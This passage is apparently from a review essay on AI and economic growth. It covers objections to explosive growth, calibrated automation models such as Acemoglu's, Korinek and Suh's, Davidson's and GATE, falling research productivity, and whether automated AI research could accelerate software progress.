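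His examples suggest that AI's effects could be long delayed but eventually large. Self-driving cars succeeded in a race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more radiologists, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job. He also mentions a more pessimistic possibility, that AI is just the latest great invention needed to keep growth at 2%, as electricity and semiconductors were. Even so, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from his essay that the effect on total growth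 may look modest even for a couple of decades.

### Nine objections and how much weight they carry

Things other than human tasks can also be bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed nine reasons why AI that could replace most human labour might still not produce growth of 30% a year, and gave each a rough probability of preventing such growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
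|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The economic and military rewards are too large for a lasting worldwide restriction | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other capital runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | It is unlikely to take more than 40 years, and the largest gains come last | 10–33% |
| Unreliable AI needs human supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | 10–33% |
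| Statistics miss the growth | Official output figures have usually had little bias | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without new technology | 1–10% |
| People prefer human services | Those services would have to be a large and irreplaceable part of spending | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
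| Physical limits stop growth | The limits are still very far away | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if each unit of output needed as much land and energy as it does now. Towns and buildings cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight reaching the Earth supplies roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. But the calculation counts farmland and forest as available for building, so shortages would raise costs well before output reached the limit.

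Factories and power stations take years to build. China's growth reached about 15% in its best years, so Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could plausibly help double that peak. They also modelled the delay between saving money and having working equipment, and found that it reduced growth only slightly, but their equations can give a larger reduction. If growth would be 50% a year without delays, an average delay of two years cuts it to about 31%, and one of five years to 23%. Construction time could therefore keep growth below the threshold even if it couldn't stop growth from accelerating.

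Investment also needs financing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that rapid automation can undermine itself if it lowers wages while investment still depends on workers' savings. The problem disappears once the owners of machines and AI systems save enough to pay for further automation. The paper derives the conditions for this but does not estimate when a real economy would meet them.

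**Regulation.** Governments could limit large training runs, keep AI out of courts and hospitals, or restrict the data that developers may use. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last, because better algorithms and cheaper chips make powerful AI easier to build over time. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Their historical example is Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s but failed to keep its industrial technology at home. This example shows how hard it is to stop other countries copying a technology, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments can limit a technology's use in their own countries, as many have done with nuclear power.

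**Experiments that take time.** This objection, which Benjamin Jones illustrated with particle colliders, is not among the nine. It resembles slow investment when researchers have to wait for equipment, but some experiments are slow for other reasons. Testing whether a drug prevents disease over ten years takes about ten years, however many AI researchers study the results. More trials can run at once, and better predictions can reduce failures, but neither shortens a necessary trial. The effect on growth depends on how much progress requires such trials, which the review does not estimate.

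**Human preference for human services.** People still pay to watch human chess players, though computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of present tasks. With an elasticity of about 0.7, output could still grow a thousandfold or more. With a human share of 25% and an elasticity of only a third, it could rise eightfold. But if that took more than eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year.

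Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth could in principle support enough computation for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, more than ten million times the present population. These physical limits are of very little use for predicting growth this century, because shortages of factories, power lines or useful designs would constrain it long before the laws of physics did.

Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, which on their scale means 33% to 66%. That conclusion depends on the nine objections not being independent. If they were, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are far from independent, because AI powerful enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably help with the others. This is reasonable for research and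 construction but less convincing for regulation, since more powerful AI could also give governments stronger reasons to restrict it.

### What divides the two sides

One disagreement is about whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for at least several decades to run a kindergarten class, rewire a renovated building or help a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always needed people, a singularity would be impossible, but growth could still be explosive for a while. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, unlimited machine work on the other 95% would raise output 3.6-fold if displaced workers did not move to the remaining tasks, and about 72-fold if they all did. At 30% growth a year, those increases would take about 5 and 16 years.

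The speed of automation therefore matters even if some tasks always require people. If output rises a hundredfold, growth averages about 58% a year over ten years but 12% over forty. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Charles Jones's account but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough. Past automation is a weak guide here because people had to design and install the machines for each new task. AI might break the historical pattern if it could do this work itself, but would probably follow it for longer if it still needed people to do it.

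Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The choice of elasticity is an example. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour, and regard values below about a third as probably too low, a range that includes Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Jones and Tonetti have the better argument about what the published estimates measure, because the elasticity between tasks should be lower than that between capital and labour. But a low elasticity between today's tasks doesn't determine how people will work in future. A company can retrain staff for the scarce work, redesign a product so that it needs less of that work, or replace a business trip with a video call. The more easily people and AI systems can make such changes, the less the slowest of today's tasks will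 limit output.

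## What calibrated models of an automated economy predict

How far slow tasks hold growth back depends on how many tasks AI takes over and how quickly. Economists and AI researchers have put numbers on both and calculated the resulting growth. In the best-known low estimate, AI adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, while in one of the highest, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The models behind these figures use similar production functions, so most of the gap must come from their assumptions about AI.

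### Acemoglu's multiplication

The low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He starts from Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. His calculation for the United States over ten years has four steps.

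1. AI could take over or speed up about 20% of tasks, weighted by the wages firms pay for them.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks (0.2 × 0.23).
3. In two experiments, one with professional writers and one with customer-service staff, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
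4. TFP therefore rises by 0.66% over the decade (4.6% × 14.4%).

Higher productivity also attracts investment, so with labour's share of income at 57%, output eventually rises by 0.66/0.57, or about 1.2%. Acemoglu thinks 0.9% may be closer, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

The result is very sensitive to the second step. Output would rise by 5% if firms found AI profitable for all the exposed tasks, and by 25% if they found it profitable for every task in the economy. Even the larger figure, about 2.3% of extra growth a year for ten years, is far from explosive, because the calculation assumes that AI saves about a quarter of labour costs and leaves out any effect on research. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it can't be used for machines that do whole jobs at almost no cost.

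The inputs also describe the AI of 2023. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that low estimates of AI's effect on output consider only the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. It cites a test of ten kinds of cognitive ability on which GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of what gradual adoption of 2023's tools would add to output, but it is weak evidence about the effect of much more capable AI.

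### Full automation within twenty years

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examined what would happen if AI took over all work. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. In their model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over more demanding tasks as computing improves. A machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines initially do 61% of tasks.

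Korinek and Suh run four scenarios in this economy, changing only how the other 39% of tasks pass to machines. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, so some always remain, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines take over every task within 20 years and growth rises to 18% a year. In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years. Both timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the fourth scenario, machines take over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail of hard tasks remains.

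The figure of 18% comes from a short formula. After full automation, output is A·(K + L), because machines K and workers L do the same work. Households then decide how much to save, and growth settles at:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of machinery, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5. The discount rate ρ (0.04) measures people's preference for consuming now, and δ (10%) is the share of machinery that wears out each year. The term η (2) measures how much people dislike consuming little now and a lot later. The result is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18%.

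To grow this fast, the economy has to save 56% of its output. The world saves about 27%, according to the World Bank data used in *GATE* (2025), which presents a larger model of automation. At that rate, full automation in Korinek and Suh's model would bring growth of only 3.5% a year (0.27 × 0.5 − 0.1). People would probably save more if machines earned high returns, so 3.5% is too low, but reaching the headline growth rate would require the saving rate to about double, in addition to full automation.

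Explosive growth also requires productive machines. If each dollar of machinery produced about 33 cents of output a year, as it does today, growth would be 9.5% a year. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar would have to produce 74 cents.

Because A is fixed, growth in this model is fast but steady. In an extension where machines also do research, A rises and output can reach a singularity. Another extension adds a fixed input, such as minerals, with a 10% share of production, and growth eventually stops, though not soon. Each tenfold increase in machinery lowers the return on machinery by about a fifth, so the economy could go through several such increases before growth stops.

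Wages follow a different path from output. Workers earn more than machines only while workers are scarce relative to the tasks that need them. With the starting stock of machinery, that scarcity ends once machines can do 82% of tasks. Some workers then compete with machines at the same tasks, and the wage falls to about a third of its starting level. Building more machines delays the fall. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years. In the scenario with a long tail of hard tasks, wages also collapse, but they start to recover around year nine, when machines are plentiful enough to make workers scarce again.

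### Davidson's forecast of the speed

Korinek and Suh simply chose 20 years and 5 years. In a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson tried to calculate the speed of automation. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI, and researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. "Effective compute" also accounts for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles.

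The model works in a loop:

1. Davidson starts with the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His central guess is 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2022. This draws on Cotra's comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and is a trillion times her estimate of the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years.
2. Less compute is enough to automate some of the tasks. Davidson's central guess for 20% of them, weighted by economic value, lies between 10³¹ and 10³² FLOP. The distance from there to full automation is the "FLOP gap".
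3. As AI becomes more useful, investors put more money into chips, chip design and better algorithms, so effective compute grows faster.
4. AI systems take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, and part of the work in the wider economy. Both speed up the next round.

The time from 20% to 100% automation depends on how much more effective compute full automation requires and how fast effective compute grows. If it requires 10,000 times as much (four factors of ten) and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If help from AI doubles the average speed, it takes two. Davidson put the chance that the transition would take less than one year at 25%, less than three years at about 50%, and less than ten years at 80%. In his central scenario, AI could do all cognitive tasks by around 2040. These were forecasts of what AI would be able to do, and firms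 could take longer to put it to use.

Some of the inputs can be measured, and they have changed quickly since 2023. GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By the start of 2025, the largest training run counted in *GATE* had used five times as much. O'Neill and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Studies cited in *GATE* find that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Together, these trends raise effective compute roughly tenfold a year.

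If both trends have continued, the largest training run of October 2026 is equivalent to about 10²⁸ FLOP in Davidson's units. Full automation would take 100 million times as much, which the same trends would reach around 2034 even if AI didn't speed up research. But spending on the largest run would have to grow more than ten-thousandfold in those eight years, since better chips would supply only a small part of the increase. The trend can't continue that long on ordinary budgets. Whether it slows down depends on the strength of the feedback in Davidson's third and fourth steps.

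Estimates of the training requirement have hardly changed, because nobody can measure it. The 2025 *GATE* model still uses about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, also taken from Cotra, with a plausible range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Observing how much work AI can do could narrow this range. If systems trained with today's compute could already do a fifth of all cognitive work, Davidson's threshold for that stage would be at least a thousand times too high, and his central date would probably be too late.

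### GATE

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, extends Davidson's approach to investment and output. Erdil started the project and Besiroglu coordinated it, so the model's agreement with their earlier review is not independent support. The announcement, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts of the model.

The first turns money into effective compute. Investors can buy chips, pay for better chip designs, which help only new chips, or pay for better algorithms, which also help every chip already in use. Building quickly is expensive because chip factories and their suppliers take years to expand. Wear and obsolescence remove about 30% of the stock of chips each year.

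The second part turns compute into automation. At the start, machines do 10% of tasks. They begin to take over more when a training run reaches roughly 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points to their share. The remaining compute runs "digital workers". One digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. All the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, would have supported only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks, even if they could have been trained.

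In the third part, human and digital workers combine with capital to produce output, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. An imaginary planner who knows the future divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. Technology outside AI doesn't improve, and growth comes from adding digital workers and ordinary capital.

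Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in the model's default results, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated between 50% and 70%. Growth reaches 23% in 2027, which would require it to rise more than sevenfold in a year from today's 3% or so. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, consider that extremely unlikely.

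To make the model less aggressive, its builders added three frictions:

- AI developers see only a tenth of the true benefit of their research spending, because others gain from it too.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks disappear never move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation.

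Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks matter less than sceptics think, but much of this result comes from how quickly their model automates tasks. With an elasticity of 0.6, making 30% of tasks free would raise the effective supply of labour about 2.5-fold if all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, or 1.7-fold if none did. Output would rise by the same factor once capital caught up. A 2.5-fold rise would mean average growth of about 25% a year if it took four years, but less than 5% if it took twenty.

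The model automates tasks quickly because the planner spends so much. The best plan for 2025 put $25 trillion into AI, about 24% of world output. Major AI firms were spending about $200 billion a year on computing in 2024, and they have spent much more since, but still only a small fraction of the model's figure. The planner invests this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner is worth a huge sum. Adding the first friction barely changes initial investment, but adding doubts about automation as well lowers it to around 15% of world output.

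Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems at least as likely an explanation. In the default version, the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute that will take, while real investors know neither. If they invest far less than the planner, the growth that depends on this investment will come much later.

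The model has many other acknowledged limitations, which could bias its growth predictions in either direction. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. But it also leaves out shortages of training data and regulations that reserve some work for people, and it assumes that software alone can replace people at every task, when physical work would need robots. It treats effective compute as a single quantity, although moving data between chips may severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. With the default ceiling on algorithmic improvement, full automation would need a run of about 3 × 10³² FLOP. Letting AI systems work longer on each task could reduce that to about 10³⁰, still within the range where the limit might apply.

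The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, praised the model's detailed treatment of chips and algorithms. His main concern was that the elasticity between tasks never changes in the model. AI that now helps experienced staff by doing routine work might later replace or supervise them, and people might take up tasks that don't exist yet. He thought many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if the elasticity changed over time. Epoch AI says the results are not its forecasts and the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

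### Results against assumptions

O'Neill and colleagues compared several published paths for output and traced most of the difference to whether forecasters expect AGI, which AI researchers generally do and most economists do not. Korinek and Suh's scenarios allow a cleaner test because they differ only in the path of automation, with the same starting economy, saving behaviour and elasticity. Changing that path moves growth from 2% to 18%. Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), likewise stresses how complex human tasks are for machines and how fast AI improves.

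| Model | Tasks AI takes over | Speed | Another important assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | Ten years | AI cuts labour costs by 27% | About 1% more output after ten years |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks each year | Never complete | No other technical progress | Growth of about 2% a year |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | All | 20 years | Saving rises to 56% of output | Growth of 18% a year |
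| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI | All | 5 years | Same as baseline | Growth of 18% a year, reached sooner |
| Davidson (2023) | All cognitive tasks | About three years from 20% to 100% | Training takes 10³⁶ FLOP | AI could do all cognitive tasks around 2040 |
| *GATE*, default | All | Growth surges within five years | About 24% of world output goes into AI at once | Growth of 23% in 2027, later above 30% |
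| *GATE*, with frictions | All | Slower | Investors have doubts and workers can't change tasks | Growth of 12% at 40% automation, above 30% near full automation |

The other assumptions determine whether full automation brings growth of 10%, 18% or more than 30%. But they have little effect until machines take over tasks much faster than they do now, as Jones and Tonetti's two projections also suggest.

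None of these models provides evidence that AI will eventually do every task. Acemoglu assumes that it won't within ten years, and the others, apart from business as usual, assume that it will. Davidson's model and GATE do calculate how fast automation happens, but the result depends on how much effective compute training requires, which GATE allows to vary by a factor of 100 million. Getting from the bottom of that range to the top would take eight years if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, but about 75 years if it grew only as fast as chips have been improving.

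## How fast research yields diminish, and whether automated AI research can outrun them

How much automated research would speed up technology depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If each improvement takes far more research than the last, even a huge workforce of AI researchers would bring a burst of progress that soon slows down. Economists have measured how fast research yields fall in the whole economy and in several technologies. There is much less evidence for AI software, where the rate matters more because better software directly increases how many AI researchers the same chips can run.

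### Eighty years of falling research productivity

The standard study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They measure effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a technology keeps improving by 2% a year while effort doubles, research productivity has halved.

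In the United States as a whole, research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by nearly half. Research productivity therefore fell about 41-fold, or roughly 5% a year. At that pace it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The national figures could be misleading if research had spread over more and more products, as in Peretto's model. Research on each product might then be as productive as ever, even though national research productivity appeared to fall. To check this, Bloom and his colleagues also studied individual technologies.

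| Technology | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a computer chip | 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Fell about 7% a year |
| Seeds for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | 1969–2009 | Rose from threefold to more than twentyfold, depending on the crop and measure | Fell about 5% a year |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Rose ninefold | Fell about 3.5% a year |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | Rose 23-fold | Fell about 5% a year |

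"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines deaths from cancer. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had fallen to just over one year. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find for a while before they become harder to find.

These similar rates of decline imply very different returns to research. If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For the whole economy, β is 3.1, which gives Davidson's r of 0.32. Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips, but the number of transistors grew by about 35% a year, so β is only 0.2 and r is about 5. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore doubled the number of transistors about five times. Forecasts for AI depend heavily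 on whether the returns to research in AI software are closer to those for chips or those for the whole economy.

Roodman repeated the calculation for the whole economy, adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages. Wages have risen faster than prices, so by this measure research effort appears to grow faster and its yields appear to fall faster. He gets a β of 4.0, which lowers r to 0.25. The measure suits a model in which research uses general output, including equipment, so it seems better for an economy in which machines do the research.

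Growth can accelerate even as yields fall, provided that a + r > 1. Bloom and his colleagues measured a decline over less than a century, while Roodman found no clear trend over a longer period. Extending the decline to earlier or later periods is a guess.

### When software supplies its own researchers

AI software could directly affect the number of researchers, whereas most technologies do so only by making the economy richer. In the case introduced earlier, where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

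The table shows two hypothetical cases in which software efficiency takes a year to double the first time. With λ set to 1, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). This factor is 0.74 when r is 0.7 and 1.17 when r is 1.3.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time taken if r = 0.7 | Time taken if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 10 months |
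| 3rd | 22 months | 9 months |
| 5th | 39 months | 6 months |
| 10th | 174 months | 3 months |
| All ten together | 53 years | 5.4 years |

With r at 1.3, the equation reaches a singularity after 6.8 years. The pace also depends on λ, which reflects how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.3, each doubling takes only 8% less time than the one before, and the singularity comes after 13 years. Forecasters who agree about r can therefore disagree about whether the acceleration would be noticeable within a few years.

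### Estimates for AI software

To estimate r, researchers compare how much software has improved with how much research went into it, both of which are hard to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. r would be 1.9 if cumulative research had grown 30-fold over the same years, and 0.8 if it had grown 5,000-fold. These growth figures are only illustrations, but counting researchers could easily give a figure near the lower one, and including the chips used for experiments could give one much closer to the higher.

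*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The ranges include values above and below 1, with much of the probability above it. These estimates make it hard to rule out accelerating progress from software alone, but the essay describes the underlying measures of research input and output as very imperfect.

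Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. They base this on past software improvements. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a later analysis from Forethought, which also published their paper, puts the chance that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration at about 50%.

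The studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that its own estimates and those of Eth and Davidson both draw heavily on one set of 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others. Errors in the 2024 estimates would carry over to both.

A different problem is that some algorithmic gains depend on the size of the training run. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the remaining gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The benefit of that switch grows with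 the size of the training run.

Nearly all past estimates of r come from years in which firms' computing power grew enormously. If much of the measured progress in algorithms appeared only because training runs became larger, the same research with a fixed stock of chips would have achieved less. Those estimates would then be too high for a loop that runs on software alone. Cunningham and colleagues likewise count the past dependence of algorithmic progress on growing compute as evidence against self-sustaining acceleration.

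### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers think of ideas and then test them, and tests use chips. Automation could multiply the thinking many times over without adding any chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how much this matters for different elasticities of substitution between research labour and compute. Their conditions, translated into the notation used here, are:

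| Elasticity between labour and compute | Software accelerates by itself if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is compute's weight in research |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find (β is below 0) |

If compute has a weight of one-half and the elasticity is exactly 1, r must be above 2. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row implausible, because it would produce an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI.

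The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58.

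But experiments have also become bigger. To learn whether an idea works in its largest models, a lab may have to test it at close to that size. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

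The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu do not choose between them. They note that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the answer. But the version with frontier experiments has weaker data. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same throughout the data, so the regression can't reliably estimate how firms respond when that number changes, as Whitfill and Wu largely concede.

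Both estimates have other problems. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the salary figures come from job advertisements and similar sources, and both series come from a period when people did nearly all the work. Even a perfect estimate from those years might not apply to a lab with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips.

Supporters of the software loop answer that the compute needed for an experiment can fall. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so a lab could speed them up as it progressed. This reply works if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability, which take less compute to train each year, but not if they must always test ideas on models close in size to their latest one. In Whitfill and Wu's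 frontier version, better algorithms increase effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so the number of frontier experiments stays the same.

Learning more from small experiments could also help. If results from models a thousandth of the size carried over to the largest ones, a lab could run a thousand experiments for the price of one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this would not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

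An elasticity of substitution between labour and compute below 1 limits the acceleration, but it could still be substantial. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research and the number of chips stays fixed. Unlimited AI labour could then only double effective research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, but could raise it 16-fold if the elasticity is 0.8. A 16-fold increase could bring years of progress in a few months, though progress would later slow down again.

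Large numbers of researchers can get in each other's way even when chips are plentiful. Growth models usually assume that each doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because a lab has to split research into useful tasks, run them in parallel and combine the results. In the notation used here, λ would fall as the workforce grew. If β is 0.4, a fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers r from 1.25 to 0.75, enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but possibly a later one.

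### How long each round of improvement takes

In the equations behind the r = 1.3 example, improvement is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before its successor can start work. Ord calls the length of each such round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

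He argues that a singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum, even over infinitely many rounds, and the gains to add up without limit. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one because the AI researchers now run twice as fast, and the next takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total, so there is a singularity. If the rounds instead took one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, however large the gain in each round.

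Generation times probably have a minimum, since training takes time and factories can produce new chips only so quickly. Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity as the normal case. Such growth could still be fast. If each round took six months and raised efficiency twofold, then fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold, efficiency would be about 33,000 times higher after two years. Ord's result is a strong objection to the singularity dates that continuous models produce, but a much weaker one to forecasts of a large rise before those dates.

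Ord also points out that recent models of automated AI research mostly describe AI's efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers of a given ability a lab could run, and leave out its intelligence. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because a lab could also make those researchers smarter. But the models usually start with AI that can already do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers what happens when people still do some of it.

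In that model, better efficiency increases the amount of AI labour, and better capability increases the share of research tasks, α, that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research cannot exceed L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where L is the number of human researchers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 100 times what the human researchers could do alone. Doubling that ceiling requires reducing the human share of tasks from 10% to about 7%.

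The model therefore has two returns to research. One is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when research doubles, and the other is the same number for the human ceiling. If only efficiency improves, people become the limiting factor and growth slows. Improving capability alone is not enough either, because a lab needs a growing supply of AI labour for the same reason that a semi-endogenous economy needs a growing population. The estimates of r for software mostly concern efficiency, so they cover only half of this question.

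### Feedback from chips and the wider economy

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still continue if other loops reinforce it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network in which progress in one technology makes research on others more productive. Better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software, chips and technology in general. Higher output then pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

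A simplified version shows why partial automation can be enough. Suppose that the supply of AI researchers depends on the product of software efficiency, chip efficiency and general technology, and that in each field they do a fixed share of research tasks, with an elasticity of 1 between those tasks and the human ones. At steady growth, each technology improves at a rate equal to its own r, times its automated share, times the growth rate of the AI research workforce. Adding the three rates together shows that growth accelerates if:

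(share automated × r for software) + (share automated × r for chips) + (share automated × r for general technology) > 1

Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of research on chips and general technology. With Bloom's values of r, the chip research lowers the r needed for software by 0.25 (0.05 × 5), and the general technology research lowers it by less than 0.02. The r for software then has to exceed about 0.73 instead of 1. Most of this reduction comes from chips, so it depends on whether returns to chip research are still as high as they were up to 2014.

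Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, also assumes that AI already does all software research and 5% of research elsewhere. It reaches a singularity within six years, but the economy is hypothetical and the equations let improvements feed back continuously. Ord's minimum generation time would rule out the singularity, though not a steep rise.

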